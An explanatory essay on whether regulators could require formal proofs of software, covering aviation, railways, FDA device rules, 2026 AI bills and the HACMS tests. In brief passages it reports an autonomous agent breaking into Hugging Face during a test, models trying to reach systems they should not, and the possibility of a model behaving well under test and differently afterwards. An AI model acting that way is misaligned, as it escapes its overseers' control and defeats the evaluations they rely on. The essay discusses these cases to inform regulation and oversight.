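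Replacing a test with a proof can be difficult because the test may serve several purposes. For the most critical software, DO-178B requires demanding test coverage. Engineers derive the tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code's branching the tests exercise. Rushby notes that this process tests the code thoroughly, forces engineers to write detailed requirements, and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A proof that the code meets its requirements would achieve the first aim but could miss the other two.

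DO-333 therefore asks for four things when a proof replaces coverage tests:

- Every requirement must have a proof or other evidence behind it, and the engineers must justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- The requirements must state an output for every possible input, which rules out some of the specifications that are too easy to meet.
- The outputs must depend only on the inputs that the design allows.
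- Someone must look for code that matches no requirement, by review or some other analysis that is not formal.

Airbus began moving formal methods from research into its ordinary projects in 2001, ten years before the new standard. It used a method it calls unit proof in place of some unit tests on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military aircraft, after working out with the certification authorities how to get it approved. An engineer writes each function's requirements as preconditions and postconditions, the C code is produced in a separate step, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets the requirements. Airbus also analyses the machine code to check that the compiler has preserved what the proof established. Moy and Ledinot write that, even with this extra work, unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it makes maintenance easier, but they give no figures.

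They do give figures for Dassault, which makes business jets. Dassault's engineers used to check by hand that unusual inputs could not break certain conditions in the flight control software, which took about a person-month for every release. From 2004 Dassault experimented with a set of automatic tools. An expert needs about a person-month to set up the analysis, and the engineers who check each release can then rerun it themselves.

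Dassault saves nothing on a single release, because the setup takes as much work as the manual check. Over ten releases, the manual checks take ten person-months and the automated ones take little more than one, so the company saves nearly nine. It would save less if a major change to the software forced the expert to redo part of the setup. Proofs were a burden for the company in the backlog example because each release brought new proof work, whereas each release at Dassault brought repeated checking that a machine could take over.

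Moy and Ledinot have a stake in this account, since Moy worked for AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools, and Ledinot for Dassault. They describe early adopters and do not say how many firms tried the same thing and gave up. They also acknowledge that Dassault's tools replaced manual analysis, not tests. But both companies already had to satisfy the regulator, so they could compare the cost of proofs with the actual cost of compliance.

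Rushby gives several reasons why aviation rules work as well as they do. Few firms build aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a culture of safety. Their aircraft are fundamentally similar and change in steps 10 or 20 years apart, so even a slow committee can keep its standard up to date. He doubts that the same standard would suit medical devices, which vary much more. The rules also need extensive supervision, for which the FAA relies on company engineers whom it approves. Rushby accepts that this may look like a conflict of interest, but argues that insiders know their systems better than outside reviewers and have more time for the work.

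Rushby wrote in 2011 that investigators had not blamed software error for any crash in passenger service. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, after flight control software acted on readings from a faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software broadly met its requirements, so proving that it did would not have prevented the crashes. Moy and Ledinot had already noted that errors in deployed systems tend to lie in the requirements.

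### Railways

Formal proof has perhaps become most routine in railway signalling. A European standard for railway control software, EN 50128, listed formal methods as "highly recommended" at its two highest safety levels. A company could use other techniques, but it had to justify leaving formal methods out. This was less strict than the British rule, which required formal methods, but stricter than the aviation rule, which permits them.

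The best-known example, the driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro, opened in 1998, three years before EN 50128 first appeared in its final form in 2001. The line's builder developed the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers refine an abstract specification step by step into code, proving at each step that the new version agrees with the previous one. This produced about 28,000 proof obligations for some 86,000 lines of Ada.

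Software automatically proved more than 90 per cent of the proof obligations, and engineers needed about seven person-months to prove the rest interactively. That is little work for so much code, but it excludes writing and refining the specification, which was much of the job. The developers reported that later testing found no bugs in the proved software, and the same company later used the method for other driverless trains.

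Driverless metro control was unusually well suited to proof. The central safety requirement, that two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track, stays the same even when passengers' demands change. A metro line also keeps its control software for many years. A single transport authority buys the system, and it has strong reason to care about faults because there is no driver to correct them.

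### What the lasting regimes share

| Regime | What the company had to do | What it gained | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orange Book, class A1 | Verify the design against a security policy | Access to a few defence buyers | The Common Criteria replaced it, and few vendors attempt their top level |
| Defence Standard 00-55 | Specify and prove, as well as test | A defence contract | The Ministry moved to goal-based rules |
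| Darlington | Show that the code matched its requirements | A licence worth millions of dollars a day | The operator rebuilt the software and kept the method |
| DO-333 | Nothing, as proof is optional | Fewer tests | Airbus and Dassault adopted proof |
| Railways | Use formal methods or justify leaving them out | Approval and contracts | Proof became routine for some driverless metros |

Proof lasted where the critical software was small or well separated from everything else, and changed little. In Canada, regulators helped create these conditions by insisting on separate safety systems and then freezing the code. A general-purpose operating system, the usual subject of an Orange Book evaluation, had to change with every new kind of disk, printer and network, and by the time the evaluators finished, customers wanted something else.

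The companies also had one customer or licence that they could not do without. Ontario Hydro could not sell electricity from Darlington without the regulator's approval, and an airliner cannot carry passengers without a certificate. A1 vendors had a much weaker reason to persist, because most of their potential customers were willing to buy a lower grade.

A strong buyer was not enough to make the rule behind SHOLIS last, even though the software was small and stable and the proofs took little effort. One difference is that Praxis was not excused from any testing in return for its proofs. Unit testing was the largest phase of the project. It took 25 per cent of the effort, nearly four times as much as all the proofs, and code proof could have found at least some of the same faults. Replacing even a third of the unit testing with proof would have saved more effort than all the project's proofs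 took. Galloway and Paige, in *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards*, later set out a general argument that a company could use to justify replacing tests with proof.

That explanation fits the aviation case, but five cases cannot establish it. The regimes differ in decade, industry, country and tools, and the Ministry may have had other reasons for changing its rules. The Darlington regime lasted even though the operator got no credit for proof, since it had to test the software as well.

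The five are also far from a random sample. They are famous, and most of what we know about them comes from engineers who did the work and were proud enough to publish it. Kelly is an exception. A supplier that gave up on a proof, or decided not to bid because a rule required one, rarely writes a paper about it. So the published record probably makes proofs look cheaper and more successful than they were.

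The sample is also narrow in a way that matters for Dougherty's proposal, because it includes only industries where companies already spent heavily on showing a government or a large buyer that their products were safe. The law already required Airbus to do enormously expensive testing, so it could offset the cost of a proof by cutting some of that testing. The company in the backlog example ships a new version every two weeks after ordinary testing and has no such legal expense, so a regulator that accepted proofs in place of tests would save it very little.

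## Could a regulator modelled on the FDA force firms to prove their software correct?

A regulator that can only excuse companies from tests has little to offer companies that never had to run them. Dougherty's "FDA-But-For-Software" would need a stronger power, like the FDA's power to keep a product off the market until it accepts the maker's evidence. The FDA has reviewed the software in pacemakers, insulin pumps and scanners for decades, but it does not require formal proofs.

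### What the FDA asks of medical software

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, need no review before sale. Class III covers the riskiest and most novel devices, including pacemakers, and their makers generally need premarket approval. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard who studies the agency, writes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that applicants submit laboratory tests on matters such as toxicity, wear and shelf life, then clinical results, including complications, device failures and patients' complaints.

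Most Class II devices take an easier route called 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Most infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body at a controlled rate, reach the market this way. If the software in the pump already on sale was never proved correct, a new pump can be equivalent to it without a proof. A proof rule that applied only to premarket approval would therefore miss most of the devices the FDA reviews.

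The agency's main guidance on software, *General Principles of Software Validation*, dates from 2002. It defines validation as objective evidence that the specifications fit the users' needs and that the software consistently meets them, which covers both validation and verification in Wayne's sense. The guidance mentions testing, inspections and analysis of the code as ways to produce this evidence. A separate guidance from 2023 lists the software documents that belong in an application, including a risk analysis, the requirements, a diagram of the architecture, test results and the known bugs that remain. Applications for riskier devices need more detail. A maker may offer a proof as part of its evidence, but neither document requires one.

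The FDA went further with infusion pumps. Between 2005 and 2009 it received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Some of the faults were in software. For example, some pumps registered a single key press as several, so a nurse who typed 10 might get 100. The agency responded by recommending that makers submit a safety case. A maker might claim that no single keypad fault can cause an overdose, argue that the pump asks the nurse to confirm any unusual dose, and support that argument with test results. Either a proof that the confirmation code always runs or a set of tests would fit well into such a case.

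FDA researchers interested in formal methods worked with the University of Pennsylvania on a generic infusion pump, a public model of how a pump should behave, with safety requirements that a maker could check its own design against. The agency never made this work a condition of sale.

The newest legal duty concerns security. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, covers devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. The maker must have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, supply updates, list the software components in the device, and follow processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security. Since October 2023 the FDA has been able to refuse to review an application that lacks the required security information. A verified component could help provide that assurance, but the law lets the maker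 choose the method.

Few makers volunteer proofs, so a regulator that copied the FDA's present rules would change little for most proof engineers. Dougherty's regulator would have to require proofs, which the FDA has never done.

### What software recalls show

According to its 2002 guidance, the FDA attributed 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, or 7.7 per cent, to software. In 192 of those cases, or 79 per cent, the fault came from a change made to the software after its first release.

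The second figure matters more for a proof rule. If the rule demanded one proof at first approval and nothing afterwards, even a perfect proof could have prevented at most 50 of the 242 recalls. To reach the others, the maker would have to repeat the proof after every change, which is the work that proof teams find hardest to keep up with. (A device has one first release and perhaps dozens of later ones, so the figure doesn't show that a change is riskier than a first release.)

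Runtime Verification's *The Future of Safety for Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2026) gives a much higher figure. It reports that problems in firmware, the software built into a device, led to recalls of more than 200,000 pacemakers and implanted defibrillators in the United States between 1990 and 2000, or 41 per cent of recalls in that period. The two percentages are compatible because every modern pacemaker runs software, while the FDA's total also includes products like gloves and needles.

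Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, argues that implants have an unusually strong case for proof because correcting a fault means surgery rather than a patch. Surgery is only sometimes necessary. In 2017 Abbott fixed a security flaw in about 465,000 American pacemakers with a firmware update that took a few minutes in a clinic. The FDA counts such corrections as recalls too, so a recall may mean an operation, a short appointment or a letter to a hospital.

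Recall figures cannot show how many faults proofs would have prevented, since that depends on where each fault lay. If half of the 242 faults came from wrong or missing requirements, proofs that the code met those requirements would have prevented at most 121 recalls, about 4 per cent of the total. The figures also leave out faults nobody noticed. When a pump gives slightly too much of a drug, the patient may just seem to be getting worse, as Runtime Verification points out, and then nobody reports a software problem.

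### What a proof rule has to settle

An imaginary insulin pump can illustrate the decisions a regulator would face. A small controller drives the pump's motor, and the pump also has a radio and a phone app with much more code than the controller. The regulator wants a proof that the pump is safe.

The regulator must first decide which code the rule covers. Demanding a proof of the phone app would be expensive and would delay every menu change. Demanding one only for the controller is cheaper, but the rule must then also require the maker to show that a fault in the radio or the app cannot make the controller do something wrong. seL4 provides this separation, and Canada's nuclear regulator insisted on it.

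The regulator must also decide which properties the software has to satisfy. Suppose the specification requires that the pump never deliver more than 10 units of insulin in any hour. A pump that never delivers any insulin would meet this requirement, so the regulator adds that the pump must fulfil every permitted request within five minutes. Somebody then has to define "permitted". If a patient asks for 6 units at noon and another 6 at half past twelve, the total exceeds the limit. The pump could refuse the second request, deliver only 4 units, or ask the patient to confirm an exception. Each choice could harm some patients, and a doctor has to choose between them, because the software could be proved correct whichever one the specification contained.

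There are some properties that nobody can specify. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, discusses a proposal to make companies that synthesise DNA formally verify that it is safe for humans. The speaker objects that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. A regulator could still require a proof that the synthesis machine's software checks every order against a list of known dangerous sequences. That property is much weaker, but a company could prove it.

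Someone must also write the specification. The maker understands the product best but gains from a specification that is easy to meet. The regulator has no such motive, but it would need experts in every kind of product it oversees. A shared specification, like the requirements for the generic infusion pump, spreads the cost across an industry and is harder for one company to weaken. It would work well for groups of similar products, like pumps or train controls, and badly for a new product that nobody else makes.

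Checking the finished proof is easier. The regulator can rerun the proof checker on its own computers, print the list of axioms, and confirm that the proof covers the code being sold. It does not have to trust the maker's staff, as it must when it reads a test report. Its reviewers would spend most of their time reading the theorem and its definitions, which took up 4,627 lines for xv6.

The last decision is when an update needs a new approval. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, the maker of a cleared device should judge whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and apply again if so. Changes that only strengthen security usually need no new application. Makers of devices that use AI can also get advance approval for a plan that sets out which changes they intend to make and how they will test them.

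Proof allows a simpler rule. The regulator approves the theorem, and the maker may then release any new version for which the checker accepts a proof of the same theorem. If the pump's programmers make the motor control more efficient, they repair the proof and release the new version. If they raise the limit from 10 units to 15, the theorem changes and they must apply again. AI agents usually repaired the xv6 proof in under an hour, so this rule probably wouldn't delay a maker much. The maker would also have to apply again after changing anything the proof relies on assumptions about, such as the processor or a sensor.

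### Protecting the engineer or requiring the proof

European law already protects data protection officers much as Dougherty's suggestion, read literally, would protect proof engineers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to appoint an officer who advises on whether they handle personal data lawfully, and forbids them to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing that job. German law goes further and allows dismissal only for serious cause.

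The data protection rule works only because it comes with a duty to appoint an officer. If a law banned companies from firing proof engineers but didn't require them to hire any, it would restrict the few companies that already employ some and discourage the rest from hiring them.

A rule that requires a proof before sale also gives investors a reason to speed up proofs, which a ban on firing proof engineers does not. Suppose a company employs five proof engineers at $300,000 each, or $1.5 million a year, and its next product should earn $400,000 a week. If the law forbids firing the engineers, investors pay $1.5 million a year and may get no proof, since the company can have the engineers write documentation. If the law forbids selling the product without a proof, every week of delay costs $400,000. A change that lets the team finish four weeks sooner is then worth $1.6 million, more than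 the team's annual cost, so investors have reason to hire another proof engineer.

That pressure also makes a weaker specification worth $1.6 million to the company if it saves the same four weeks. An engineer who refuses to sign off on a weak specification costs the company money when her judgment matters most, so protecting engineers would help. A sensible rule might require the proof and, like the data protection rule, forbid retaliation against the people responsible for it.

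### Ways round the rule

Companies have found ways round most kinds of approval rule, and few of the methods depend on what evidence the regulator wants.

Choosing an easy specification is like designing a product for the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Regulators had approved them based on the test results. Requiring a proof that emissions stayed within the limit in every driving condition would have made cheating much harder, because the proof would have had to cover normal driving as well as the test. But Volkswagen could still have proved that emissions stayed within the limit "under test conditions", and a busy reviewer could have missed that restriction.

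A company can also redefine its product so that the rule covers less of it. Boeing had the 737 MAX certified as a variant of an aircraft first approved in 1967, which spared it some of the work a new design would have needed. Software is even easier to divide, so the maker of the insulin pump could move the dose calculation from the controller to the app and call the app an accessory.

A regulator's powers depend on how the law defines the systems and incidents it covers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems after certain incidents. It covers only systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken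 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would apparently not have covered that breach, because it began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

The FRONTIER Act, a competing bill in the House of Representatives, closes two familiar loopholes. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later substantial modifications, so a developer cannot stay under the limit by training a model halfway and calling the rest an update. The bill also combines a developer's spending with that of its affiliates over three years, so a developer cannot avoid coverage by splitting the company.

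Congress wrote some exemptions into law in 2016, when it removed several kinds of health software from the FDA's authority over devices, including wellness apps, electronic patient records and some programs that advise doctors. This was reasonable, since the FDA could hardly review every exercise tracker, but it gives a company near the line a reason to describe its product as advice. Similarly, a company that sells a diagnostic kit to hospitals usually needs the FDA's permission, while a laboratory that designs and runs its own test mostly has not needed it. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to end this difference, but a federal court in Texas struck it down the following year.

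Relocation has happened with software too. In December 2016 Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without the permit California required. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, Uber sent them to Arizona, which required no such permit. The move took about a day, and a company that sells only code wouldn't have any vehicles to move. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, though the permit might not have prevented the crash, which investigators blamed mainly on an inattentive safety driver.

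A software regulator could limit this by applying its rule to every product sold in its country, wherever the company wrote it, as the FDA does with drugs. This approach works less well for a free download or a service on a foreign server.

Companies can also promise evidence and then not deliver it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies after approval. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of these commitments and submitted another 8 for review, but had done neither for the other 51 (60 per cent). A software regulator that let companies release now and finish the proof later should expect something similar, because it would give up most of its leverage when it approved the software.

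### Who would review the proofs?

A shortage of reviewers can delay a rule, as it did in the EU. Stricter rules for medical devices came into force there in 2021, and makers needed certificates from private bodies that governments had approved. There were too few of these bodies, so in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028, largely to keep existing devices from disappearing from hospitals.

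A regulator that required proofs would need reviewers who can judge a specification, and they are scarce. The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year as equivalent to older ones. If a fifth of them, 600, each needed a month of such a reviewer's time, the work would take 50 people. That is about a twentieth of the 1,000 or so proof engineers whom Dougherty guesses work in American industry, which seems manageable. At the same rate, a regulator that reviewed 100,000 ordinary software products once a year would need more than 8,000 reviewers. A broad rule is therefore out of reach for now, even if AI writes all the proofs.

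Letting companies choose and pay outside reviewers would increase the supply of reviewers but make them somewhat less independent. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), safety claims for AI systems already rest entirely on tests that the companies run themselves or on outside assessors that the companies select. The loss of independence matters less for proofs than for tests because the regulator can rerun a proof, but an assessor who wants to be hired again has little reason to object to a specification that is too easy to meet.

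### When approval regulation works

Carpenter and Ezell ask when an FDA-style regime is feasible. They define approval regulation as requiring both testing and a veto based on the results. They take no position on whether the FDA's own regime is worth its costs.

The combination changes how firms behave. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the firm would collect on its own, so the firm tests more. A drug company also earns most of its profit from its newest products, so it has reason to keep the regulator's trust even when its current products sell well. The main cost is the testing rather than the regulator's decision. The difference would presumably be even larger for proofs, since rerunning a proof takes hours and writing it may take years.

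FDA-style regulation depends on conditions that Carpenter and Ezell find in the drug industry but doubt exist in frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models). The last column of the table below applies the same conditions to a rule requiring ordinary software to be proved correct.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI | Ordinary software with required proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clear product to regulate | A particular molecule | Users can alter a model or add tools to it | A particular version, but new ones appear constantly |
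| Firms the regulator can identify | The firm that files the application | Few developers, but many firms that deploy their models | Huge numbers of firms, plus volunteers |
| Tests that measure the risk | Trials count known harms, such as liver damage | Harms may be new, with no known probabilities | Proofs cover every input, but only for the stated properties |
| Testing the regulator can see | Registered trials in hospitals | Much of it stays inside companies | The regulator can rerun the proof |
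| Development the regulator can see | Insurers and pharmacies notice unlicensed drugs | Large training runs need large data centres | Almost invisible |
| Supportive industry and professions | Few firms per disease, and doctors who prescribe | Few leading developers, and professional rules still forming | Few proof engineers, and no licensing of programmers |

Carpenter and Ezell identify two obstacles as the most serious for applying this kind of regulation to frontier AI. The first is enforcing rigorous testing and limits on developing and releasing models. The second, which they think may matter most, is that approval regulation relies on large samples and well-defined harms. A drug trial can compare liver damage in 5,000 patients who took the drug and 5,000 who did not. Regulators cannot run thousands of trials of a catastrophe, and some of the possible harms may not have occurred to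 anyone.

AI testing has been compared with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave well during a test and differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions, even if nobody programmed it to.

Another difference is that an unapproved drug does little harm on a shelf, while someone can steal an unreleased model, and the model can do damage during development. Approval before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, for example. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of also requiring approval for large training runs or data centres.

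They reply to their own objections in several ways. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could report it, which would make secret development difficult. If costs keep rising, only a few firms will remain, and they will be easier to supervise. But more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so a threshold based on computing power will catch fewer dangerous models each year unless the regulator lowers it.

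Another reply, supported by the FDA's history, is that a regulator and its tools can improve together. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act gave the American government power over drugs only after they were on sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Scientists developed better trials over the same period. A software regulator could begin with a few products, such as pumps and train controls, and cover more as tools improved. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that gradual learning is a poor plan if nobody can recover from the first serious failure.

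They also doubt that strict rules always lose to lax ones. European countries long approved drugs on weaker evidence than the United States did, but over time they moved towards the American standard, perhaps partly because drug companies wanted access to the large American market. A country with many software customers might have similar influence, though programs are easier to deliver across borders than drugs.

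Other critics reject the FDA itself as a model. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites President Trump's complaint that the agency's process is "slow and burdensome" and keeps advances from people who need them. The complaint applies fairly directly to proofs. If an update would fix a dangerous fault in the insulin pump, patients remain at risk for every week the maker spends repairing the proof. A regulator would need an emergency route for such fixes, and companies would then be tempted to call every update an emergency.

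### The law in December 2026

No major European or US law on software or AI requires a formal proof. Most require documentation, some require an outside assessment, and the US federal arrangement for advanced AI is voluntary.

| Law or agreement | Position in December 2026 | What it demands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models apply, and most for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or later | Documents, testing and an assessment before sale, often by the maker itself |
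| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers must report exploited vulnerabilities, and the main duties start in December 2027 | Security assessment, with outside assessors for some products |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 | No evidence before sale, but disclosure in court |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosure |
| White House accord | Six companies have signed | Internal controls and an outside auditor, voluntarily |

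The EU AI Act comes closest to approval. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, the maker must manage its risks, document it, and carry out a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements. Companies can assess many of these systems themselves. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish this kind of rule from FDA-style approval, in which the regulator decides based on the firm's tests. A proof could count towards the evidence of accuracy and robustness, but firms would rarely choose one for a machine-learning system, because few people could write a specification for a good job applicant.

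The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that can connect to a device or network, so it is much closer to a general software law. Makers must design products securely, release them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and supply updates. Most may assess their own products, but makers of some critical kinds of software, including hypervisors and firewalls, must use an outside assessor. If the EU wanted to require proofs, these critical products would be the natural place to start, since they are often small and other software depends on them.

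The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without showing that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the maker refuses. A company might want a proof for its defence, but no regulator will ask for one before the product goes on sale.

New York's RAISE Act will make large developers of frontier AI models publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. California has a similar law. Neither law requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

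Six companies signed the White House accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It consists largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), and President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. In early December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December, to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor under the accord may find that a model tries to access systems it should not, but the auditor cannot stop the company from releasing it.

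### Proposals to vet AI models like drugs

The administration has been less hands-off in practice than the accord suggests. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Vanguard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Out of Control recounts that Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett made comments pointing towards an FDA-style regime for AI, which the White House chief of staff then partly walked back.

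By July the administration was considering a different approach, an independent body that would vet AI models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision and gets its funding from them. A similar body for AI could probably hire specialists more easily than a government agency, which matters because so few people can judge a specification. But it would depend on the companies it vets for funding. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that such design choices will decide whether the regulator works.

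Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called in October for an approval system modelled on the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework that would require approval for high-risk systems before release and would also require AI companies to hold a federal charter to operate, renewed every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*). The framework does not define "AI company", so a bank or car maker that trains its own models could not tell whether it needed a charter.

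Other proposals leave companies free to release a model unless the government acts. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. According to Vanguard, Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if a judge approved and there were an immediate risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, outside evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours, and the developer could pay them as long as this did not affect their independence.

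Anthropic's draft places the legal burden of proof on the government, which cannot stop a sale without convincing evidence. FDA-style approval instead requires the company to provide convincing evidence before it can sell. When a model is new, neither side may have much evidence.

Three bills before Congress in early December would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department power over frontier models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

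| Bill | Who tests the model | How the government can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a release that looks unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

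Only the MONITOR Act would create full licensing, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which would address dangers that approval before release misses. The Act would also let the regulator limit how quickly companies increase their models' abilities, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

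The FRONTIER Act, as first introduced in July, focused more on disclosure and audits. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer above the training threshold would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Any such developer with more than $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.

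All three bills rely on testing and evaluation, and nothing in Hashim and colleagues' comparison suggests that a developer would have to prove anything mathematically. That is reasonable for the models themselves, since nobody knows how to write a specification for a safe general-purpose model. But engineers can write specifications for the ordinary software that a model runs inside, which controls the files it can open and the networks it can reach. The SAFE AI Act's government-set standards could in principle require a proof that a model under test cannot reach the internet except through an approved channel. This requirement would cover a small, fairly stable piece of code at a handful of companies, much as Canada's rule covered the shutdown systems at Darlington.

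It is uncertain whether any of the bills will pass. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models. But Trump remains president, and the law firm expects divided government to affect the scope and timing of any new law.

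## Which dangers does a required proof protect against, and which does it miss?

Dougherty expects a law requiring proofs to provide real assurance under some threat models but not others. This is fairly easy to check for ordinary software, because researchers have spent years looking for bugs in verified systems and DARPA has paid professional hackers to attack some of them. For AI models, the claim rests much more on argument than on evidence.

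### Coding errors that users meet by chance

A compiler turns programmers' code into instructions for the machine, and a faulty compiler can put errors into a correct program. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a tool called Csmith to find such faults. Csmith generates random C programs, each with only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the rest, that compiler was almost certainly faulty.

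Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the makers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two free compilers that much of the world's software depends on. Every compiler, including CompCert, which Leroy's team had proved correct, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

But CompCert's mistranslations all came from outside its proof. Six were in the front end, which reads the C code and which nobody had verified at the time. In one case, a function checked whether −1 was at most a value that could only be 0 or 1. The answer is always yes, but CompCert's version answered no. It apparently treated both numbers as ones that can't be negative, and in that form a 32-bit −1 becomes 4,294,967,295. Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. (Another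 program, the assembler, rejected the oversized numbers, so nobody ended up running the bad code.)

The main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith had tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no case where the newest version produced wrong code. No other compiler in the study did as well, and all the others had bugs in the middle stage, where a compiler rewrites code to make it faster. CompCert's proof covers that stage.

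The comparison slightly favors CompCert, because GCC and LLVM do more of this rewriting and so have more chances to introduce errors. Csmith also didn't generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so CompCert could have had undetected faults there. Neither limitation seems enough to explain such a large difference.

### Coding errors that attackers look for

If one input in a billion triggers a bug, a product that handles a million random inputs a day will fail about once every three years, and few customers will notice. But an attacker who has read the code can send that input at any time. A million random tests would have only about a one in a thousand chance of finding the bug, whereas a proof covers every input.

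Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that researchers found in 2014, was a bug of this kind. One computer could send another a short message, claim that the message was much longer, and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the claimed length, so it returned the message along with whatever lay next to it in memory, sometimes including secret keys. The missing check corresponds to the binary search obligation that every read must stay inside the list.

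DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested proofs against real attackers. In its threat model (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*), the attackers had complete knowledge of the vehicle, including all the source code, but no physical access to it. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

A team of professional hackers first spent six weeks on the unmodified vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. They connected to one vehicle, a small quadcopter, while it was flying, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

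Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines of it, using languages and tools that rule out memory errors like Heartbleed. They proved that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that any valid message it receives eventually reaches the motors. The hackers had another six weeks, with full access to the code and design, but could not break in by radio.

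The researchers then rebuilt Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots or fly itself. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack it, but the hackers quickly got into the flight-control computer. After the rebuild, the hackers tried for six weeks and failed to get in.

In a harder test, the attackers started inside the aircraft. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a flight from Mesa, Arizona, in February 2017, in which the Little Bird flew itself while a safety pilot sat with his hands off the controls. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the helicopter's central computer. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that they took over some subsystems but could not affect the helicopter's safe operation.

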